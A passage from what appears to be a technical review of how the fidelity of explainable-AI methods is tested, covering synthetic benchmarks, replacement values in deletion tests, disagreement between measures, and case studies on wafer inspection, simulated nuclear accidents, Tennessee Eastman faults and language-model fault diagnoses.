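Nobody can check a fidelity score for an opaque model directly, because the correct explanation is unknown. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) point out in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that people who use explanations must therefore trust the explanation method and the measure used to evaluate it, as well as the model.

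Researchers test fidelity measures on models whose reasoning they can read, or on data in which they have planted known patterns. Some compare the measures with one another, in theory or in experiments, and others change a test's settings to see whether the result changes.

### Models that anyone can read

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the transparent models in use: linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks with parameters set by hand. Most studies with these models test explanation methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead took an explanation they believed to be perfect and looked at the scores the fidelity measures gave it.

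They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, each 128 by 128 pixels. The shapes lie on a black background in the first set and on photographs of textures in the second. The trees had to predict a number that depends on how many of each shape an image contains. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one pixel, so only the pixels on that path affect the output. These pixels formed the explanation, and each one's weight reflected how well its test had sorted the training images. The table gives the mean scores on the 2,000 images that each tree had not seen in training, with standard deviations in brackets.

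| Measure | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.34) |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.49 (0.35) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | 1 | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.16) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.6) | 86 million (11 billion) |

According to the paper's abstract, the best measure deviated from perfection by 30%, but none of the means matches that figure. The best mean, 0.787, is 21% short of 1. The closest number to 30% is that measure's standard deviation, 0.296, which describes how much the score varied between images. On the textured backgrounds, the best mean is 51% short of 1. The infidelity figures for those backgrounds can't all be right either, because with a mean of 86 million and the reported maximum of 47.8 billion, the standard deviation could be at most about 2 billion.

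Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the measures are too unreliable for real use. That conclusion assumes the explanation deserved a perfect score, which is doubtful because its weights describe how useful each pixel was across all the training images, while the correlation measures compare them with drops in the output for a single image.

A small alarm tree shows the difference. Suppose it outputs 1 if both temperature and pressure are high, and 0 otherwise. The temperature test did most of the sorting in training, so the weights are 0.8 for temperature, 0.2 for pressure and 0 for a level reading that the tree doesn't use. Replacing either the temperature or the pressure with a normal value cancels the alarm, so the drops in output are 1 for temperature, 1 for pressure and 0 for level. The correlation between weights and drops is only 0.69, although the explanation gives nonzero weights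 to exactly the inputs the tree uses. The area over the perturbation curve has a different problem. It is an average drop in output, and the trees' outputs lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so an image with an output of 0 could never reach the supposedly perfect score of 1.

The contrast between the two backgrounds is better evidence against the measures. Both experiments used the same labelling rule, type of model and method of producing the explanation, yet the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the photographic one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to unnatural inputs, since a blacked-out patch blends into a black background but not into a photograph of gravel or cloth. A plant that runs in several modes also has no neutral background for masked inputs to blend into.

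They also describe a problem with classifiers that have a catch-all class for inputs that fit no other class. Altering an input from that class usually leaves it there, so deletion tests reveal little. In a fault classifier, the catch-all is often "normal". If the model misses a fault and outputs "normal", replacing readings with normal values will hardly ever change the output, so a deletion test cannot evaluate the explanation of the miss.

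### Known rules in the data

A second approach controls the data but leaves the model opaque. Moustafa reports early doctoral work on this in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*. Each synthetic dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 inputs. A known rule determines each row's label, and a record shows which inputs the rule used. The 12 rules range from a straight line in one input to a threshold on the sum of ten squares. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of 4,082 datasets that combined these rules, then kept 11 datasets spaced across the range from worst predicted to best. An explanation scores well if it lists the rule's inputs in the correct order and leaves out the others.

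Moustafa's test measures fidelity to the data rather than to the model. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, reviewed 65 papers and put such tests in a separate category, because a model may have learned something other than the rule. The distinction matters here because the datasets Moustafa chose include the worst-predicted one. The model has presumably learned least of the rule on that dataset, so an accurate explanation of the model should score badly there. Moustafa found that the complexity of the data can affect the scores, which could mean either that the explanations got worse or that they accurately described worse models.

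Moustafa also checked the scoring by adding errors to the recorded rules, and reports that scores fell as errors increased, as intended. The scoring can therefore detect mistakes, but only by comparing the rules with the data.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested whether the two kinds of fidelity correlate. They made eight datasets of single-sensor signals. Each signal is 150 time steps of noise with one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In each dataset, the two classes differ only in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). They trained two neural networks to separate the classes in each dataset, with at least 90% accuracy in 15 of the 16 cases.

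Baer and colleagues gave explanations from three attribution methods two scores. The first measures how well the highest attributions overlap with the planted pattern. The second compares the model's confidence after removing the time steps with the lowest attributions with its confidence after removing those with the highest, and a large difference counts as high fidelity. The overlap score was better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was better for the other class in six. The average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

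These results don't show which score is flawed, if either is. Baer and colleagues accept that a network may recognise a level shift from its edges alone. An accurate explanation would then mark only the edges and get a poor overlap score. A longer pattern also gives a network more redundant evidence, so removing individual steps may do less damage. The experiment does show that a good removal score is not evidence that an explanation has marked the right part of the signal. An engineer trying to locate a fault needs that evidence, but in a working plant usually only the removal test is available.

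### Benchmarks with several signals

Industrial plants record many signals at once, and several papers from 2026 test explanations on multichannel data. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which presents a classifier with built-in explanations, uses four synthetic datasets with four channels and 128 time steps. Short shapes inserted into the noise determine which of three classes a signal belongs to, and an answer key marks where they are. In one dataset, the last channel also carries a weak offset that depends on the class, but the key does not mark it. A network could reasonably use that offset, and an explanation that correctly highlighted it would lose points.

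*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of forecasts on synthetic data with planted causes, using four channels, 96 past steps and 24 future ones. The paper argues that any fidelity test on real data has to alter the inputs, so the result depends on how the tester chooses to alter them. The synthetic data avoid this problem, but they follow the same structural assumptions as the paper's proposed explanation method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. Its method scores blocks of related sensors and time steps together, and the planted patterns are also blocks, so the test may favour the method.

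In *GRAIL* (2026), a generative model fills the removed stretches with realistic values, and the proposed method calculates its scores from the explained model's response to them. The fidelity test then uses the same values for every method. The proposed method beat all 12 alternatives on every dataset, but some of that lead comes from sharing replacement values with the test. Similarly, the small model's Shapley values lost their advantage when the test used replacement values from another operating mode.

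*xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package, could reduce this problem by letting researchers generate test data with shared tools instead of designing data around their own methods. Its measures vary in how strictly they compare an explanation with the marked region. One calculates the fraction of the total attribution that lies inside the region. Another checks only whether the highest score lies inside it, so an explanation can pass even if most of its attribution lies outside.

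*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that one score per input cannot faithfully describe a model's overall behaviour because it leaves out how signals influence each other over time. For example, separate scores for the feed, the reactor and the separator do not show that a disturbance travels through them in that order. The paper proposes a network of influences instead, but nobody has yet built a method that meets its criterion.

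The synthetic benchmarks record what is in the data but not what the trained model uses. A tester could address this by feeding readings from the Tennessee Eastman simulation to a model with a known formula, such as *f* = 2*T* + *P* + 3*TP*. The tester would then know the effect of replacing any reading, and the readings would still reflect control loops and time lags.

### Three measures with three different winners

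Even complete knowledge of a model does not settle which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a single model of four inputs, here called A, B, C and D. All four read 1 in the case to be explained, and the replacement value is 0. The proof needs only these outputs:

| Inputs left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
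| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |
| A, B | 1 |

Three explanations compete. The infidelity test removes one input at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-scored inputs.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
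|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For the second explanation, keeping only B and C gives an output of 7, so its sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing B and C leaves A and D, which give an output of 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

Each explanation scores best on a different measure. Input A has by far the largest effect when removed alone, so it belongs at the top of an explanation that predicts the effect of removing single inputs. But A and B together produce an output of only 1, so they are a poor choice for a short list that has to support the output by itself.

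Shanklin and colleagues attribute such reversals to the ambiguity in what an explanation claims, so more careful measurement would not remove them.

The proof shows only that reversals are possible. *DocXEval* gives some evidence of how often measures disagree in practice, by comparing the rankings they give to explanation methods over all its datasets and models. One measure, which checks whether the scores of a group of inputs match the effect of removing them, has rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others. Infidelity and monotonicity are not correlated with any of the other measures. These two also found no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods, so the lack of correlation may come from noise rather than a difference in what they measure. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one measure often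 came last on another.

### The same measure with different settings

Velmurugan and colleagues report that in tests on tabular data, even a single measure's results depend on the size and type of the changes to the inputs, so rankings may reflect the test and not the explanations. They cite two studies for this, which is weak support for a general claim about tables of sensor data. They also note that researchers usually evaluate LIME and SHAP with the same test, although the two methods' scores mean different things.

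The evidence from images is more extensive. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a range of replacement values, including zeros, averages, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value.

They also prove that this happens with linear models, so the complexity of neural networks cannot be the only cause. If the test sets removed inputs to zero, the best possible methods include Integrated Gradients and RISE. If it adds random noise instead, the best are methods based on the model's gradient alone. A model with two inputs, *f* = 3*A* + *B*, shows why. At *A* = 1 and *B* = 5, setting *A* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *B* to zero lowers it by 5, so *B* looks more important. But a shift in *A* changes the output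 three times as much as an equal shift in *B*, so *A* looks more important under the second test. In a plant, that test would also depend on the units, since shifts of one degree and one bar are not comparable until someone rescales the readings.

The insertion test gave much more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues advise against relying on it. In that test, 80% of the score comes from images that are still very unlike the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score comes from fairly realistic images. The stable insertion rankings may therefore reflect how quickly each method turns an unrealistic image into a recognisable one. None of the existing replacement values they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

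The same problem appears in Baer and colleagues' results on time series. In the removal test of Integrated Gradients on one network and one dataset, the class with the short pattern got the better score when noise replaced the readings, but the class with the long pattern got the better score when zeros replaced them. The choice of replacement therefore changed which class appeared to have the more accurate explanations.

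### What a tester can do about it

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This would prevent a study from presenting only the measure on which its method scores best. But it does not identify the best explanation, and in the four-input example it would produce a three-way tie. Adding measures also helps little if they are similar. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve both measure how much the output drops when highly scored inputs are removed, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

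A fixed protocol would make studies comparable and stop testers from choosing replacement values after seeing the results, a manipulation that Picard and colleagues consider possible. But any fixed choice favours some methods. If removed inputs were always set to zero, the methods that perform best under that rule would have a lasting advantage, whether or not zero is a meaningful value in the plant.

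Shanklin and colleagues would choose the fidelity measure by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected credit applicant the main reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

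An operator looking for a faulty instrument is in a similar position to this applicant, so a test that replaces one signal at a time would suit the task better than one based on Shapley values. An assessor who wants to know how much a model relies on each sensor might reasonably prefer the Shapley split. Shanklin and colleagues admit that the purpose leaves some choices open, including how to treat joint effects in general. Replacing one signal at a time still fails when either of two factors would be enough on its own, as with the two reactor thermometers.

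An explanation's purpose gives clearer guidance on which replacement values to use. A credit notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal customer. The equivalent for a plant alarm would be a state just below the alarm threshold.

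## Tests of explanations on industrial models and simulated plant faults

Researchers have tested explanations of industrial models in two ways. Some apply fidelity measures such as the deletion test, which requires them to choose replacement values for the deleted inputs. Others introduce a fault into a simulated plant and check whether the explanation highlights the right signals. This known-fault check needs no replacement values, but it compares the explanation with the plant, not the model.

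### Four classifiers of silicon wafers

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, applies the deletion test to wafer maps. A wafer map is a picture showing which chips on a silicon disc passed their test and which failed. A ring, scratch or cluster of failures can help engineers find the production step that caused it. In the public collection WM-811K, people have sorted 172,950 maps into nine classes, and about 85% of the sorted maps show no defect pattern. Wafer inspection is not safety-critical, since a wrong label wastes chips and time but endangers no one.

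The researchers trained four image classifiers, three times each, from different random starting points. DenseNet121 and ResNet18+CBAM are convolutional networks, the type that Grad-CAM was designed for, and ResNet18+CBAM has extra layers that weight parts of the image. ViT-Tiny is a transformer that cuts each 64-by-64-pixel map into 256 patches and uses attention weights to share information between all of them. Swin-Tiny also uses attention, but only within small windows, and it merges patches from stage to stage until its last layer produces a small map, much like that of a convolutional network.

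Each classifier was paired with the explanation method that suits its structure. For three of them this was Grad-CAM. For ViT-Tiny it was Attention Rollout, which estimates how much each patch feeds into the final decision. It takes the table of attention weights at each of the network's 12 layers, mixes it equally with the identity matrix to allow for information that passes the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results together:

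$$R^{(\ell)}=\left(\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I\right)R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

Here *Ā* is the average attention table of layer *ℓ*. One row of the final product shows how much each patch contributes to the network's summary of the image, and this row becomes the heatmap. The heatmap is the same whichever class the tester asks about.

The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. The first column of numbers averages over three training runs and 594 maps per classifier. The other columns come from one run and 198 maps.

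| Classifier and its explanation | Replaced by zero | Random order, replaced by zero | RISE, replaced by zero | Own explanation, replaced by blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

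When deleted values are replaced with zeros, Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny has less than half the area under the deletion curve of Grad-CAM on any of the other three classifiers. It also scores best in eight of the nine classes and on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. The abstract reports an effect size above 1.1 for all three comparisons, but the detailed results give about 0.95 for Swin-Tiny. But ViT-Tiny is the weakest classifier of the four, with an average F1 score of 0.747 across the classes, compared with 0.853 for DenseNet121, so a factory that chose its model by this deletion score would get worse labels.

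Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks, apparently because its heatmaps had almost no relation to the failed chips. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.04 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.02 for DenseNet121. For ResNet18+CBAM, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper-left corner of every example wafer, whatever the defect. The DenseNet121 heatmaps were nevertheless very stable, with a median similarity of about 0.99 when the researchers slightly rotated or shifted the wafer maps or blurred them with noise, so a stability test alone would have rated them highly.

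Low resolution could be part of the problem, because the last layer of Swin-Tiny has only 2 by 2 cells for these maps and Grad-CAM can do little more than pick a quadrant. To test whether the method matters, the researchers applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, which keeps its finer grid of patches throughout. The area was 0.492, about the same as for a random order. The attention weights of the last layer gave 0.367, compared with 0.211 for all 12 layers. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the ranking of the four classifiers, because the model stays the same and only the explanation changes.

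RISE, which uses random masks, reduced the areas to between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. This suggests that the networks' own explanations miss many pixels that matter. But RISE masks pixels by setting them to zero, which is the same change the deletion test makes. It also needs more computation, because it runs the model once for every mask, while Attention Rollout needs only one run per image.

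The researchers then repeated the deletion test on the four original pairs, replacing pixels with a blurred version of their surroundings instead of zeros. ResNet18+CBAM came first and DenseNet121 second, while the two transformers fell from the top to the bottom. The researchers consider zero the better choice for wafer maps because it represents the empty background. They add that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. However, they acknowledge that zeros in the middle of a wafer create patterns the classifiers never saw in training. The random-order areas come from the test with zeros, so they cannot be used to judge whether even the best blur result, 0.559, is better than chance.

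The ranking changed again on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which has photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, such as carpets, metal nuts and transistors. The networks had already learned from ordinary photographs, and the researchers trained each one only once to separate good items from defective ones. Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM had the best area, 0.413, and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst of the four, 0.770. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. On ViT-Tiny, the area for RISE rose from 0.656 to 0.989 with a finer grid of masks, although the researchers tested that grid on only 50 images instead of 200. Testers who use RISE as a reference therefore also have to check its settings.

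MVTec AD also includes outlines of the actual defects. The ViT-Tiny heatmaps overlapped them best, with a score of 0.244, compared with 0.141 for the next-best of the four pairs. These overlaps are low partly because the researchers counted the top half of each heatmap as highlighted, which is far more than a small defect covers. The ViT-Tiny heatmaps also had the worst deletion score, so selecting an explanation by its overlap with known defects would have led to a different choice than selecting by this fidelity test.

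### Replacement values for simulated nuclear accidents

A wafer map has a background value that can represent "no information", but it is harder to choose such a value for reactor readings. In *Study on Quantitative Comparison between Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2023) tried to find a suitable one through experiments at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

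Their network receives 19 signals over 900 seconds, or 17,100 values, from a computer simulation of reactor accidents. It has to distinguish three sizes of steam generator tube rupture and two sizes of main steam line break. It classified 91.6% of 20,000 test cases correctly. The researchers compared Integrated Gradients with three other attribution methods: a gradient-based version of SHAP, DeepLIFT, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. For 500 correctly classified cases, they replaced up to 10% of the values, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how fast the probability of the correct accident fell.

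They tried four replacement values for a reading *x*: a random number, zero, one, and 1 − *x*. The results varied greatly between them. To choose one, Kim and colleagues reasoned that a neutral value should leave the network unable to tell which accident is happening, so that each of the five gets a probability of 1/5. They measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the output,

$$H=-\sum_{c=1}^{5}p_c\ln p_c$$

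where *p_c* is the probability of accident *c*. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and reaches its maximum of about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. The researchers replaced the readings gradually until none of the original ones remained, working by random points, by whole signals or by blocks of 45 seconds. Only zero increased the entropy in all three orders. With zero, Integrated Gradients lowered the probability of the correct accident fastest, and a random order hardly lowered it at all.

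The entropy criterion guards against a replacement value that itself resembles one of the accidents, but an uncertain output does not mean that the input is a possible state of the reactor. If the readings were scaled so that zero is the bottom of each signal's range, the test gradually moves all temperatures, pressures and flows to their minimum. The training data included no such state, and the network's uncertainty may reflect only that.

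Replacing deleted inputs with zero may also have favoured Integrated Gradients. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a deletion test with zeros favours a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients. The accident network is not linear, so the proof does not establish whether the test favoured Integrated Gradients here. Kim and colleagues do not claim that Integrated Gradients is the best method for nuclear models in general. They also note that their comparison can identify the best of the four methods but cannot show that the best method's explanations are valid. The same four researchers later published a paper on the topic in *Progress in Nuclear Energy* in February 2025, according to the IDEAL Lab (2025) at Sejong University.

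A simulator can also supply more realistic values to replace removed parameters. Shin, Kang and colleagues used a simulator this way in 2025 at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*. Their model diagnoses abnormal events in a simulated pressurised-water reactor from 391 parameters. When they removed a parameter, they replaced it with its value in normal operation at the same moment of the simulation.

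The test removed up to ten parameters, starting with those each method ranked most important. The area under the performance curve was 9.38 for LRP, 9.60 for Grad-CAM and 9.96 for saliency mapping, another gradient-based method. A lower area is better, so LRP did best. A model that lost no performance would presumably have an area of 10 over ten steps, so the model kept about 94% of its performance on average while losing the parameters that LRP ranked highest. The comparison did not include removal in random order, so it does not show how much damage losing ten arbitrary parameters would have done.

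Shin and colleagues also use the deletion test to compare models. Their preferred model arranges the parameters on a grid in which neighbours belong to the same part of the plant. Its area of 9.38 was better than the 9.69 of a model with randomly arranged parameters, and they conclude that its explanations have higher fidelity. But this comparison changes the model as well as the explanation, so a steeper fall could also mean that the preferred model is more sensitive to altered readings.

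### Faults that the researchers know in advance

Researchers usually test explanations on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, by checking them against known faults. Gravanis and colleagues describe two earlier studies of explanations on this process. In 2021, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman combined LRP with an autoencoder, mainly to make fault diagnosis more accurate. In 2022, Bhakte and colleagues applied SHAP to six faults that most detection systems recognise easily.

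Gravanis and colleagues extended the comparison to harder faults and asked whether Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree, and whether the methods' results make sense for a chemical process. Neither question tests whether the explanations match what the network did, and the study reports no fidelity score. The table shows some of the two methods' scores for two faults. The researchers rescaled the scores to average about zero for each method and fault.

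| Signal | Fault 11, Integrated Gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, Integrated Gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling-water valve | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
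| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |
| Total feed valve | −1.24 | 0.39 | −1.40 | 0.48 |

For fault 11, in which the temperature of the cooling-water supply varies, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on the top three signals but on little else. SHAP barely separates the third signal from the ones below it. SHAP ranks the total feed valve fourth, while Integrated Gradients ranks it last of all 53 signals. An operator who saw only the top three would not know about this disagreement.

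The methods also differ on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. Fault 8 is a random variation in the amounts of chemicals A, B and C in one of the feeds. Gravanis and colleagues prefer SHAP here, based on how far its top signals deviate from normal. They assume that deviations are largest close to the root cause, because the automatic controls absorb the disturbance further away.

If large deviations make an explanation good, the best explanation is a list of signals ranked by deviation, which can be made without a model. The criterion therefore cannot show that SHAP describes the network better, though it may be a reasonable way to choose which signals an operator should look at. Future known-fault checks could include such a list for comparison, because an attribution that points to the fault no better than the list adds nothing to the operator's search.

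Fault 8 also shows how an explanation with high fidelity could fail a known-fault check. The network's inputs include the plant's analyses of A, B and C in the reactor feed. These are the measurements closest to the disturbance, yet the highest score for any of them is 0.43 with Integrated Gradients and 0.09 with SHAP. These scores may describe the network accurately, because temperatures and valve positions respond sooner than the delayed chemical analyses, so a network can learn to recognise the fault from its downstream effects. An accurate explanation of such a network would leave out the signals closest to the root cause.

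Conversely, if a network relied on the compressor to detect a cooling fault, an inaccurate explanation that named the cooling circuit would pass the check and hide the network's flaw.

Even a correct list of signals may omit what the network used to choose the label. Faults 4, 11 and 14 all disturb the reactor's cooling circuit. Fault 4 is a sudden step in the water temperature, fault 11 is random variation in it, and fault 14 is a sticking valve. The network has to tell them apart largely by how the signals change over time. Gravanis and colleagues averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began, which reduced each signal to a single number and removed the timing.

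### Written diagnoses from a language model

Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, give operators of the Tennessee Eastman process a written account of what went wrong. Their system detects faults with PCA, the linear technique that describes normal operation by a few combinations of signals. An alarm sounds when a statistic called *T*² stays above its threshold for six readings in a row. The contribution of signal *j* to this statistic is

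$$\mathrm{CONT}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{a}\frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}\,p_{j,i}\,x_j$$

where *x_j* is the signal's rescaled deviation from normal, *p_{j,i}* is its weight in combination *i*, *t_i* is the current value of that combination, *λ_i* is its normal variance, and *a* is the number of combinations. The contributions add up exactly to *T*², so they are an accurate account of the alarm.

The system sends a language model the six signals with the largest contributions, their percentage changes, and a description of the plant. The language model then proposes three root causes and explains how each could have produced the changes. Its output is a hypothesis about the plant. The detector raised the alarm, and the language model receives no information about the detector except those six signals.

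Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 15 faults. PCA missed four of them. When the prompt listed the 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included the right one among its three suggestions for seven of the remaining 11 faults, and o1-preview did so for nine.

Khan and colleagues scored the answers generously, accepting related faults as correct because six percentage changes from one moment cannot show whether a temperature has stepped up or is varying randomly. Under these rules, three causes picked at random would include a correct one for about four of the 11 faults on average. An operator with little time may consider only the first suggestion. If only that suggestion counts, GPT-4o was right for four faults and o1-preview for five.

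The researchers also ran the test without the list of causes, to imitate faults nobody has seen before. Both models then named a cause related to the true one for eight of the 11 faults. "Related" is a looser standard than matching a numbered fault, and it depends on the scorer's judgement.

Fault 10, a random variation in the temperature of a feed, shows how persuasive a wrong explanation can be. The flow of chemical A had risen by 44%, and the stripper was hotter and using more steam. GPT-4o's explanation was that the A feed had been lost and the controls had overcompensated, but its response acknowledged that this left one of the six changes unexplained. The explanation from o1-preview was a slow decline in the chemical reaction, perhaps from an ageing catalyst. The controls would respond by adding more A, unreacted material would build up, and the stripper would need more steam to remove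 it. This explanation was wrong, although it accounted for all six changes. The researchers caught the mistake with the known-fault check because they had introduced the fault themselves, whereas an operator would have had only the explanation to go on.

Khan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to PCA, which did not select signals directly linked to the feed temperature. The contributions describe the alarm accurately but may not contain enough information to diagnose the plant.

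### A display that removes part of the explanation

Attributions often include signals that make no sense to an operator. UNIST's nuclear system compares these signals with a model of the plant's physical flows and hides those that do not fit. This makes the explanations more plausible at the expense of fidelity.

Shin and colleagues trained their network on 425 simulated scenarios covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events, such as leaks, a loss of condenser vacuum and faulty valves. LRP scores the parameters for each diagnosis. A rule then keeps only the contributions that support the diagnosis, so the physical check excludes any evidence against it.

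For the check, the researchers built a model of how mass and energy flow between 30 parts of the plant. When the network diagnoses a leak, for example, the software sets the corresponding flow to "high" or "low" and traces the consequences through the plant. The result is a tree whose branches are possible paths of the disturbance. Each part of the plant gets the highest LRP score among its parameters, and each branch *b* gets the sum over its parts:

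$$\mathrm{score}(b)=\sum_{c\in b}\;\max_{i\in c}R_i$$

Here *c* is a part of the plant and *R_i* is the score of its parameter *i*. The display shows only the parts on the highest-scoring branch, even if other parts have high scores. Because the rule adds scores instead of averaging them, a long branch with many moderate scores can outscore a short one with a single very high score.

The table shows the effect in the three published case studies.

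| Diagnosed event | Main parts according to LRP | Main parts on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
| Loss of seal water to a coolant pump | Reactor, coolant pump, steam drying and reheating | Reactor, coolant pump, volume control tank |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

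In each case the filter removes one of the three main parts, and another part replaces it on the display. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the essential service water system may have been relevant to diagnosing the condenser fault, but they write that showing it could interfere with the operators' reasoning because it does not directly help to cool the condenser.

This may well spare operators a pointless search. But the same system also appears in the explanation of the steam generator leak, a very different event. If the LRP scores are accurate, the network may have learned an accidental pattern in the simulated data, like the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". An engineer would want to investigate this before the plant used the model, but the filtered display hides the evidence.

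The filter also starts from the network's diagnosis. If the network mistakes one event for another, the software traces the consequences of the wrong event and selects evidence that fits it, so the operator sees a physically consistent explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Without the filter, a strange mixture of highlighted systems might have given the operator a reason to doubt the diagnosis. The network was right in 99.98% of its tests on 315 new simulated scenarios, so there were few mistakes for which to examine the display.

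The deletion score of 9.38 applies to the LRP scores before filtering. To measure the fidelity of the display, a tester would have to replace only the parameters of the parts the display shows, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from replacing the same number of top LRP parameters. The difference would indicate how much of the model's reasoning the filter hides.

No operators took part in the study. Shin and colleagues expect the display to increase trust, but they leave a usability evaluation to future work. The case studies show that the display agrees with a flow model, but they do not show that it helps anyone diagnose a fault.

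### What a simulator leaves out

The readings in all the plant-data tests described here came from simulators. This made it possible to know the fault and, in the UNIST study, to replace readings with fault-free ones, but it also limits what the results can show about a real plant.

A simulated fault starts at a known time and has a chosen size. The UNIST scenarios cover 60 seconds of each event and vary its severity in even steps. A real leak may grow over days, begin during a change in power or overlap with a failing sensor. The network might then rely on different signals, and the fidelity scores and known-fault checks from the simulator would not cover that case.

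The test scenarios also come from the same simulator as the training data. If the network has learned a quirk of the software, the test data contain the same quirk, so accuracy stays high and a good explanation will correctly show that the network relies on it. Only plant data can show whether the pattern exists outside the simulator. The finding on the essential service water system therefore remains ambiguous, because it could reflect a flaw in the network or a real side effect that the flow model leaves out.

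The flow model has a similar limitation, because Shin and colleagues designed it to match the simulator. In a working plant, someone may have left a bypass valve open or temporarily connected two systems during maintenance. Evidence of a disturbance travelling along such a path would contradict the flow model, so the filter would remove that evidence when it was most needed.

FaultExplainer's language models may also have benefited from descriptions of the Tennessee Eastman faults in their training data, because those faults have been public since 1993. A company's own plant has no such literature, so the results obtained without a list of causes may overstate how well the system would handle a new fault there.

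Checking explanations against known faults is harder in a real plant because the true cause is often uncertain. Engineers may not agree on a diagnosis until after an inspection, and they may record the part they replaced rather than the event that damaged it. An explanation that differs from the record could be wrong, or it could reveal something the investigation missed.

Fidelity scores from simulated faults also do not transfer easily to a working plant, because a tester there cannot rerun the process without the fault to get the replacement values. On the wafer maps, changing the replacement value moved the best explanation to third place, with the same models and images.

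## How trust is measured, and whether it follows fidelity

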